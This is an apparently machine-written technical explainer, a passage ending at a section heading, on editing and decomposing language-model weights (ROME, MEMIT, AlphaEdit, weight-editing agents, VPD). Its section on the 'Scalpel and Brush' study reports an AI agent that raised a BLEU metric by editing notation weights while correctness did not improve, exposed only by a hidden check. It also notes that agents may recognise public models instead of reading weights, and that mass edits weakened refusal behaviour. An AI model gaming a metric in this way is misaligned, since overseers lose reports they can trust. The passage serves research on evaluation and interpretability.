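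The first term is small when the model, with $z$ in place, gives "Rome" a high probability after the prompt $p$. The second penalises any change in the model's predictions after another prompt, $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes the tower as the same kind of thing. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. This step is itself an activation intervention and changes no weights. The last step edits the weights to make its result permanent.

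For that step, let $K$ be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use at this layer, and $V$ the matrix of their values. The derivation assumes that training has left $W$ (the layer's $W_2$) as the best linear map from one to the other, in the sense of least squared error. Such a map satisfies

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The new matrix $W'$ should keep that error as low as possible while mapping the new key exactly to the new value:

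$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

Since $W$ already has the lowest possible error, the error of $W'$ is that minimum plus $\|(W'-W)K\|^2$. "The smallest change" therefore means the smallest total change in the layer's outputs for existing keys, which is not necessarily the smallest change in the weights.

A Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, a vector with one entry for each coordinate of $v_*$, takes care of the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

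$$W' K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ removes $V$, which nobody knows. Writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, which is symmetric and which we assume has an inverse, leaves $(W'-W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and hence

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Putting this into the constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ fixes the multiplier:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

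The numerator is the difference between the value we want and the value the layer now produces, and the denominator is a single number. Nobody has the full set of keys $K$, but the formula uses only $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from neuron activations on Wikipedia text. The overall scale of $C$ cancels out.

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one edit, but it is not sparse. In GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments, $W_2$ has about 10 million entries, and the edit can alter all of them.

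We can also work out what the edit does to any other key $k$, at any position of any prompt:

$$(W'-W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit adds the same vector for every input, pointing from the old answer towards the new one, multiplied by how closely the input's key resembles the Eiffel Tower's. The multiplier is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's own key, $k_*$, and 0 for a key with no overlap. This suggests looking for side effects among other subjects whose keys resemble $k_*$.

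### The edit with two neurons

Suppose the layer has two neurons and its output has two coordinates, the first of which raises the logit of "Paris" and the second that of "Rome". Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, the Eiffel Tower's key gives $Wk_* = (4, 0)$, all of it for Paris. The gap is $v_* - Wk_* = (-4, 4)$. With $C$ equal to the identity, the denominator is $k_*^\top k_* = 9 + 1 = 10$, so $\Lambda = (-0.4,\ 0.4)$ and

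$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0.6 \\ 1.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix gives $W'k_* = (-0.6 + 0.6,\ 3.6 + 0.4) = (0, 4)$, as required.

Suppose the Louvre's key is $(0, 4)$. Before the edit, it also produced $(4, 0)$, and afterward it produces $(2.4, 1.6)$. Paris still scores higher, but its margin has shrunk from 4 to 0.8 because the two landmarks share the second neuron.

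$C$ is meant to limit this damage. If the second neuron is active on a lot of other text, $C$ might be a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4. The formula then puts more of the change on the first neuron. The Eiffel Tower still maps exactly to $(0, 4)$, while the Louvre's output becomes about $(3.57, 0.43)$, so Paris still leads by more than 3.

### Three tests of an edit

The constraint guarantees the new value only for the averaged key $k_*$ at one layer, so success on the edited prompt is close to built in. Meng and colleagues therefore put most weight on prompts that the calculation never used. They assembled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, each of which normally comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. The three tests are:

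- **Efficacy:** on the edited prompt, does the model now give the new answer a higher probability than the old one?
- **Generalisation:** does it do the same on paraphrases, such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to"?
- **Specificity:** on neighbouring facts, such as the location of the Louvre, does the model still prefer the original answer?

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compares ROME with several other methods on 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each starting from the original model. In the table, constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, and MEND is a separate network trained to turn the gradient from one example into an edit.

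| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The methods score almost the same in the first column, so the other two are more useful for comparing them. Fine-tuning teaches the model the new fact and its paraphrases but also changes many neighbouring facts. Constrained fine-tuning leaves most neighbouring facts intact but fails on half the paraphrases. Only ROME does well on both. Over 2,000 edits to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 99.9% on the new facts, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbouring facts, where the unedited model scored 83.0%. Plain fine-tuning left only 10.3% of neighbouring facts intact.

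These scores are lenient in one respect. They compare only two answers, so the new answer can beat the old one without being likely. The average margins are more informative. After ROME edits, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 points on paraphrases.

Free text is a harder test because the new fact has to be combined with other knowledge. The researchers edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then prompted it for directions to the tower from Berlin. Its output recommended a train from Berlin's main station to Rome. When prompted for what was across from the tower, it gave the Vatican. The researchers also edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the model then generated text describing him collaborating with the surgeon Joseph Lister. It still wrongly placed another physicist,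 Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as constrained fine-tuning's when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

Meng and colleagues cite another result as evidence that they had found the right place. When they repeated the edit at other layers and tokens, it generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Editing attention weights in later layers could make the model give the new answer to the original prompt, but not to paraphrases. They interpret this as the difference between knowing and saying, with each located in different weights. They also acknowledge that each edit is narrow, because ROME stores an association in only one direction.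 "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" therefore need separate edits.

### From one fact to thousands

If the account of MLPs as memories is right, it should hold for more than one fact at a time. But ROME performs badly when it is used to edit many facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used it to insert 10,000 real-world facts into GPT-J one after another. The model's accuracy on the edited prompts fell from 26.4% to 21.0%, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

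Their replacement, MEMIT, changes two things. First, it stores all the facts in one calculation. A single matrix can't generally satisfy thousands of exact constraints, so MEMIT drops the constraint and minimises the total squared error over old and new associations together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, this is the main difference between the two objectives. The solution is

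$$W' = W + R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, each column of $R$ is the gap between a new value and the present output, and $C_0$ is the estimate of $C$ multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old associations. For a single fact, this is the ROME edit scaled down slightly. In the two-neuron example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, it closes 10/11 of the gap.

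Second, MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The researchers find the vector that the residual stream should hold at the subject's last token after layer 8. They edit layer 3 to supply one sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, recompute the activations, edit layer 4 to supply one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. With the same 10,000 facts, the edited model got 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases right. It got 26.6% of unrelated facts right, almost the same as before the edits.

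Protection in MEMIT is still a compromise, because old and new associations compete in one sum. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove the competition. They collect keys $K_0$ for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and construct a matrix $P$ that projects onto the directions those keys don't use, so that $PK_0 = 0$. An edit of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

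and the layer's output for every key in $K_0$ stays the same, however large $\Delta$ is. In the two-neuron example, protecting the Louvre's key $(0, 4)$ means that the edit may use only the first neuron. The change becomes

$$\frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which takes the Eiffel Tower to $(0, 4)$ and leaves the Louvre at exactly $(4, 0)$. (AlphaEdit also penalises large edits, which this ignores.)

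With 100,000 real keys, there are rarely any completely unused directions. Fang and colleagues therefore use directions that the keys hardly use, with eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ below 0.01, so the equation holds only approximately. AlphaEdit still performs much better than MEMIT. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it scored 98.9% on edited prompts, 94.2% on paraphrases and 67.9% on neighbouring facts, compared with 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. But the unedited model scored 89.5% on those neighbouring facts, so AlphaEdit disturbed a good deal of the knowledge it was designed to preserve. The proof covers only the sampled keys and does not guarantee that an edit will preserve a neighbouring fact whose key lies partly outside the directions they use.

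Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity on the original models. They then extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also harmed the model's general ability and its tendency to refuse unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families, which they attribute to architectural differences that break the method's assumptions, for example about where in the model to find the subject's key.

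### Agents that edit weights

ROME and its successors require the researcher to decide what kind of thing the weights store and where. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* gave those decisions to a leading language model. It studied the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, diagnosed why that model's reasoning fell into loops, and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This appears to support the case for editing weights, because the language model formed a hypothesis about what the weights do and derived a change from it, and the change worked on problems held back from the search. But *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an agent may find such an edit by search rather than by understanding. The Qwen experiment also included no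 random edits of the same size for comparison.

Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) supplied those controls in *Scalpel and Brush*. Their agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fairly light model, and edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. It had full access to the weights and a pool of training examples, could write its own analysis code, and could score up to 50 candidate edits per run on a development set. In the "brush" task, it could change at most 131,072 weights to improve a score. In the "scalpel" task, it had to zero the weights of as many MLP neurons as possible without lowering the score by more than 0.01. The researchers ran each task three times and tested the final edits on two problem sets the agent never saw.

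The first subject was differential equations, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the written answer matches a reference, symbol by symbol. Without telling the agent, the researchers also substituted each answer back into its equation to check whether it was correct. All three brush runs raised BLEU on the unseen problems, by 0.11 to 0.17 on second-order equations, from about 0.46. Random edits of the same size in the same layers changed BLEU by less than 0.01 on the development set, so the direction of the edit mattered. Telling the model in the prompt to use the reference style didn't help. But the edits did not consistently raise the share of correct solutions, which was 76–83% on the first unseen set, compared with 81% for the original model.

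The agent had worked out that BLEU depended on notation, such as whether the model wrote an exponent as `x^{2}` or `x^2`, and had edited the weights accordingly. In one run it trained a detector on 85 neurons in the last layer to recognise when the model was about to choose whether to use a brace. It then added a single direction to those neurons' columns of $W_2$, in proportion to the detector's weights, to favour the token with the brace. This is a rank-one edit of the same form as ROME's, but its key represents a point in the text rather than a landmark. The edit is quite a good explanation of how the model chooses notation, but it did not improve the model's mathematics, and only the hidden check showed this. When the researchers made another run's edit 1.5 times as strong, BLEU stayed above its original level while the share of correct solutions fell from 80% to 40%.

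The second task was classifying short Reddit comments by emotion. The score, macro-F1, directly measures how well the model assigns the seven labels. The original model did this very badly. Only 39% of its answers named one of the seven emotions, and its most common answer on the development set was "sympathetic", which was not one of them.

| Version of the model | Macro-F1, first unseen set | Macro-F1, second unseen set |
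|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Prompt with definitions of the emotions | 0.135 | – |
| Edit that only makes the model pick a valid label | 0.101 | – |
| Random directions in the same weights | 0.103 | – |
| The agent's edits, three runs | 0.396–0.451 | 0.455–0.476 |
| Standard regression written into the same weights | 0.424 | 0.464 |

This time the improvement was real. In two of the runs, the agent trained a linear classifier on the model's final activations and wrote it into the embedding rows for the seven labels, which also serve as the unembedding in this model. In the last row of the table, ordinary ridge regression does about as well once someone knows where to write, so the agent's contribution was to find the place and form of the edit. Koltcov and colleagues leave open whether an automatic search could have found them too. Because the agent in effect installed a probe,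 the edit's success doesn't show that the original model used the information about emotion.

The scalpel results were less consistent. On the equations, the agent removed 12.5%, 15% and 22% of the MLP neurons in its three runs. Standard methods that removed an equal share from every layer failed at 5%. The two smaller cuts also passed on both unseen sets. One removed 31,360 neurons and the other 37,632, with only 86 neurons in common. Removing a neuron without lowering the score therefore doesn't show that the neuron was idle, since the model can do just as well with that neuron and without tens of thousands of others. The 22% cut passed on the development set even though the share of correct second-order solutions there fell from 88% to 72%, a drop that the BLEU score again did not reflect. On emotions, the three runs removed 14%, 21% and 55% of neurons, and the largest cut failed on the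 second unseen set. An automatic search without a language model removed 15.9% and passed.

Other tests from the same month suggest that agents can't yet do this reliably. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing weights. The best agents could tell what small networks did and could write working control policies without running them, but they could not repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. An agent may also recognise a public model instead of reading its weights. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) guards against this by shuffling the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Agents must then find a hidden behaviour, or make a model say "violin" after "ladder" without changing anything else.

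*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for explanation. Leading models edited the weights of weaker ones to make them perform tasks that models can also learn from examples in a prompt. Most of the edits wrote into the weights the same kind of vector that such examples produce in the activations. The sparsest edits did this by changing the keys and values of a few MLP neurons, so that the vector appeared only in the right context. Edits that the leading models finished generally did about as well as fine-tuning, and had the advantage that a person could read in the weights what had changed.

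## The case for splitting the weights into parts first

ROME edits a whole MLP matrix, the study of the indirect object task ablated whole attention heads, and the weight-editing agents removed whole neurons. Advocates of parameter decomposition object to all of these units and would divide the weights differently. The architecture fixes the boundaries of each head, neuron and matrix, and there is no particular reason for training to give each one a single function.

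A small example shows why the choice of parts matters. Suppose a layer has the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and only two kinds of input ever reach it, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Splitting $W$ by neuron means treating its two columns as separate parts. Both neurons are active on both inputs, so the layer always needs both columns. But the same matrix is also

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

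On $(1, 1)$, the left-hand matrix gives $(2, 2)$ and the right-hand one gives zero. On $(1, -1)$, the left-hand matrix gives zero and the right-hand one gives $(2, -2)$. Each input now uses only one part, so removing the other changes nothing. Researchers need data to find this split, because it depends on which inputs occur and nothing in $W$ distinguishes it from any other split.

Both of these matrices have rank one, like ROME's edit. Each has the form $u v^\top$ and turns an input $h$ into $u\,(v \cdot h)$. The part's read direction, $v$, determines how strongly it responds, and its write direction, $u$, determines what it adds.

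Lindsey and colleagues also avoided treating neurons as units, but the features they used belong to a separate network with a different architecture. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights that produce the behaviour, and therefore to derive a precise edit from it. Any selection of weight parts, by contrast, is itself a possible setting of the original model's weights.

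### From APD to VPD

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), early in 2025. It required that the parts add up to the model's weights, that the model need few of them on each input, and that each be as simple as possible. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, ran the model with only the top $k$ parts, and trained the parts to keep the output the same. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three obstacles to using APD on real models. Each part took up as much memory as the whole model. The method worked only for a narrow range of settings, including $k$, and nobody would know the right ones in advance. Gradients also often estimate importance badly, a problem that attribution patching shares. Their method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one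 parts, trains a network to predict which of them matter on each input, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the small artificial models that Braun and colleagues had used to test APD, and in two harder ones on which APD struggled.

In May 2026 a team led by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, extended this approach to a complete language model. They called the method adversarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD, because it searches for the most damaging removals instead of using random ones.

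### Importance values and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave over. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, because a layer may pack in more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

A separate network predicts a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every part at every token position. A value of 1 means that removing the part would change the model's output, while 0 means that researchers should be able to remove all or any fraction of it without effect. The leftover $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0. The predicting network takes in activations from every layer of the model. Based on its listed dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

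To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each part by a mask $m_c$ drawn from the range between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

An importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1, an importance of 0.4 allows any mask from 0.4 to 1, and an importance of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1. ($\Delta$ also has a mask, which this formula omits.) The researchers run the model with $W'$ in place of $W$ and compare its predictions with the original model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Each token position has its own masks, so this is not yet a lasting edit to the model.

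### Why every combination has to work

Removing all the unimportant parts together and checking that the output stays the same can miss parts that cancel each other out. Suppose part A adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so this check would class both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5. VPD's masks include the case where A is at 0 and B is at 1, so the output stays the same under every permitted mask only if both parts have high importance.

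Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample, a decomposition with one part for each training text $x$. That part is a small set of weights $\theta_x$ with which the model produces exactly its original output on $x$, and it has an importance of 1 on that text and 0 on every other. The decomposition therefore reproduces the model perfectly on all the training texts, using only one part each time. But it is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the model. It would fail on new text and reveals nothing about how the model computes its output. VPD's test excludes it because the parts made for other texts have an importance of 0 on $x$, so the masks can switch any of them back on, and they then interfere with the output.

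Methods that find features in activations have a milder form of this problem, called feature splitting. When researchers allow more features, the method may replace one general feature with several narrow ones. The team compared VPD with transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate an MLP using few active features at a time. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57.0% of them had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000. When the team gave VPD eight times as many parts, the equivalent figure was 2.7%. This comparison somewhat overstates VPD's advantage, because parts from different VPD runs seldom resemble each other closely. The better evidence is that the number of parts in use stayed about the same however many were available.

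Explanations that pass the strict test can also be combined. If one set of parts is enough for one prompt and another set is enough for a second prompt, whatever mixture of the remaining parts is present, then the two sets together must work on both prompts. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations until they covered the whole model.

### The training objective

VPD trains the parts and the importance network together, to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

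| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output under masks chosen to do the most damage | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Having many important parts at once | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Parts that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | The average squared entry of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

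The weights look lopsided because the terms have very different scales. For example, the average squared entry of $\Delta$ was only 0.0000024 at the end of training.

The importance term sums $g_c^{\,p}$ over all parts and averages the total over tokens. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the term becomes more like a count of the parts in use. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the sum when $p$ is 2 but about 0.16 when $p$ is 0.4, so by the end of training the term heavily penalizes even slight importances.

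Rank-one parts are not always simple, which is why the frequency term exists. Two unrelated mechanisms with the same write direction add up to a single rank-one matrix:

$$u\,a^\top + u\,b^\top = u\,(a + b)^\top$$

Separating two combined parts doesn't lower the importance term, because at least one of the two matters whenever the combined part does. The frequency term multiplies each part's total importance $s_c = \sum g_c^{\,p}$ by $\log_2(1 + s_c)$, again averaged over tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, a part with an importance of 1 on 500 of them contributes about 4.5. Two parts that each have an importance of 1 on a different 250 contribute about 4.0 together, so the split lowers the total.

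The two reconstruction terms differ in how the researchers choose $r_c$. For the stochastic term, they draw each value at random between 0 and 1. With thousands of parts, random draws almost never hit the most harmful combination, so they can badly underestimate the worst case. For the adversarial term, the researchers search for that combination by gradient ascent, adjusting the values of $r_c$ to make the divergence as large as possible.

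An unlimited search would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add a stray 0.01 or −0.01 to some logit. With random signs, these mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1 in size. A search could keep every positive contribution, remove every negative one and shift the logit by about 50, even though the model was not really using any of these parts. The researchers therefore evaluate a decomposition by applying the same values of $r_c$ to a whole batch of texts. A combination tuned to the noise in one text will usually have little effect on the others, but a real fault in the decomposition should show up in many.

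### A four-layer language model in parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own four-layer model with 67 million parameters for the experiment, using the Pile, a public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts and left its embeddings whole. About 10,000 of the parts ended up in use. On average, 205 parts, or 2.1% of those in use, had an importance above zero at any one token position.

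The next table shows how well the model predicts unseen text with different parts in place, leaving out $\Delta$. Lower loss means better prediction. For each loss, the last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
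| All parts, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The difference in loss is small, but late in training even small improvements take a lot of computation. With only the important parts in place, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. That is impressive for 205 parts at a time, but the shortfall is as large as the improvement the original made over the remaining 88% of its training.

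The comparison with transcoders is mixed. For a given number of active parts, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations. That lead disappeared when the team trained transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is. In one matched comparison, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and VPD by 0.42. Some transcoders were trained to work from the imperfect output of earlier transcoders. They raised the loss by as little as 0.32 in that setting, but by 1.6 to 2.2 when given the original model's activations, which should have been easier to work from. They had apparently learned to correct one another's errors rather than imitate the MLPs. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

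The attention layers give the most direct support for the claim that heads are the wrong units. Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token, and this one has such a head in its second layer. VPD found one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix that together produce this behaviour, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both have their largest weights in that head but substantial weights in others too. Removing their joint contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had attended to them strongly. Ablating only the previous-token head would therefore have removed only some of the mechanism.

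Another query part in the same layer responds to most forms of "to be". It usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is", because the key parts it works with respond to those words. It still responds strongly after "she" or "they", but removing it there usually changes nothing because those key parts don't respond. So a strong activation is a poor guide to whether a part matters.

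### "The princess lost her crown"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept all the parts fixed and searched for new importance values, so that as few parts as possible would still yield "her". In one search, the model only had to predict "her" with the unimportant parts removed, while in the other it also had to do so under random and adversarial masks.

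The simpler search found just six parts, which form two routes. Four of them carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", through the first layer's MLP and the last layer's attention. The other two, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and favour an object pronoun. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". It is a neat explanation, but adversarial masks destroy it:

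| Probability of "her" | These parts alone | Random masks on the rest | Adversarial masks on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts are sufficient for "her" but give it a higher probability than the full model does, which is suspicious. Many other parts favour other words, and the six include nothing to counteract those parts when a mask restores them. The account with 150 parts is much more robust, but adversarial masks still lower the probability from the model's 0.586 to 0.443, so it misses something too. Both searches also rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than one that matched the model's, so neither explains why the model's probability was 0.586 rather than higher.

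At least one of the two routes matters in the full model, because removing that route's last part, in the final layer's attention output, changes the top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", the strict search found 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 at the same positions. The simpler search again found six. Running the princess prompt with only those six produced "his", so male pronouns may be the model's default unless something indicates a woman.

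A prompt about brackets gives better evidence that adversarial masks are the right test. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. When the researchers removed the parts that carry the output of the second layer's attention at "v", the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same kind of parts from their 158-part account of the prediction. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result. With all parts outside the account switched off, it stayed at about 1.000, as if the removed parts did nothing.

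Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same fault affects most published searches for a small subnetwork behind a behaviour, since these rarely use adversarial masks. Their experiments cover only their own model, so this is still a conjecture, but it fits one earlier result. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets of heads to remove from their indirect object circuit, the circuit and the full model disagreed far more than under random removals.

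### Editing one part

If the parts are real units of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that "o" would follow ":". Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so they couldn't change what follows every colon. But they found a part in the third layer's MLP that responds to punctuation at the start of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same punctuation elsewhere. They kept its read direction and changed its write direction so that it strongly promotes "o".

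This is a rank-one edit to the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. The decomposition had already supplied the read direction, so the edit needed no training examples of its own.

For comparison, the team used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learns a small low-rank addition to a matrix. They trained it on either 10 or 947 examples, each containing the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded "o" in the right place and penalised changes to the surrounding predictions. The team compared the methods' side effects at the same probability of "o", both on those neighbouring tokens and on ordinary text from the whole dataset.

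| Compared with the edit by hand | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects in other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | LoRA does better | The edit does better |
| LoRA, 947 examples | LoRA does better | LoRA does better |

The edit therefore outperforms fine-tuning only when the fine-tuning uses very little data, and only on text unlike that data. It was the first editing technique the researchers tried, and a better choice of write direction might reduce the side effects. But they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons, and most behaviours will probably be harder to isolate.

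### How far the decomposition holds

The evidence so far comes from one small language model. The training settings imply that the decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's own training. But the importance network is eight times the model's size, so splitting the model into parts probably took more computation than training it.

The decomposition also fails its own test if the search for damaging masks goes on long enough. This table shows how far the masked model's predictions move from the original's as the search takes more steps:

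| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, so some ways of removing only supposedly unimportant parts do more than half as much damage as removing everything. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want perfect robustness, for the reason given earlier, but they do not know how much robustness is enough. This matters because the argument for combining explanations depends on the unimportant parts being removable in any mixture, and at present that holds only for mixtures that a short search can find.

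A different random starting point also leads to rather different parts. The team matched each part in one run with the most similar part in another, and the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.28. Identical parts would score 1, and untrained parts score 0.01. The read and write directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81, though they have only single directions to match rather than whole matrices. The researchers suggest this may be because a model has many equally valid decompositions. If so, finding a part in one run doesn't show that it is a natural unit of the model.

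VPD does not yet explain how the parts work together, either. The accounts of the pronoun and the bracket show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt. They don't describe the function that connects the parts, and nobody could use these accounts to calculate the model's output without also running the model. The researchers hope eventually to reverse engineer whole networks this way, but Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely and was turning to more immediate safety work.

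### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Because VPD learns its parts, they may reflect the pressure of its training objective as much as the model's own computation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids this doubt by studying single weights in models whose training forces most weights to zero. But such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, according to Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. Their own method introduces sparsity after training instead. It approximates each matrix by a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

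$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ pairs with a row of $B$ to form a rank-one part. Because both vectors are sparse, each part connects only a few of the layer's inputs to a few of its outputs. The method limits the number of nonzero entries and minimises the average squared change in the layer's output on a sample of text, adjusting $A$ and $B$ in turn. Unlike VPD, it has no importance network and does not require that only a few parts matter at a time.

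For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, the approach came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while the competing methods needed about a million. Yan and colleagues then looked for the parts behind four behaviours, including the indirect object task. Their circuits needed fewer nonzero weights than those from transcoders or VPD to preserve a behaviour, or to disrupt it when removed. Exact factorisations with dense vectors needed more, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix. The comparison used a version of VPD trained to reproduce the matrix's own output, because the version its designers built never got close enough to the original model's loss in the single-matrix test.

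But these parts match the original weights less closely than VPD's do. With a strict limit on nonzero entries, $AB$ approximated $W$ with a relative error of 42%, while VPD's parts add up to almost exactly the original matrices. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. They reduced it to 3.44 by training the remaining nonzero values to predict text. That matched the loss of a sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much data, but a circuit found in the retrained model is not strictly a circuit in GPT-2. They also warn that their parts are not unique and can depend on the sample of text, the starting point and the chosen level of sparsity. In the largest model they tested, which has 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix.

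## When the two interventions are the same operation and when they differ

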